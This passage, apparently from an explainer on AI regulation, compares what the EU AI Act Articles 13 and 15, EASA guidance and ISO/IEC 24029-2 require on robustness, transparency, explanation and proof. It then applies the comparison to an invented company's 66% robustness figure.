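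ISO/IEC 24029-2, an international standard from 2023, sets out a methodology for using formal methods to assess the robustness of neural networks. Like other ISO standards, it is voluntary unless a law or contract makes it binding.

| Text | Robustness | Transparency | Explanation | Proof required? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 15 | An appropriate level, with measures against adversarial examples where appropriate | Accuracy levels in the instructions | No requirement | No |
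| AI Act, Article 13 | The tested level, in the instructions | Enough for users to interpret the output | Relevant information, where applicable | No |
| EASA guidance | Evidence in proportion to the risk, including tests | Function, limits and assumptions | Suited to the situation | No, but formal methods can supply evidence |
| ISO/IEC 24029-2 | Its main subject | Not its subject | Not its subject | Only where a law or contract adopts it |

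The invented company could therefore use its 66% figure as evidence under any of these texts, but it would have to argue that two brightness levels is an appropriate limit for its product.
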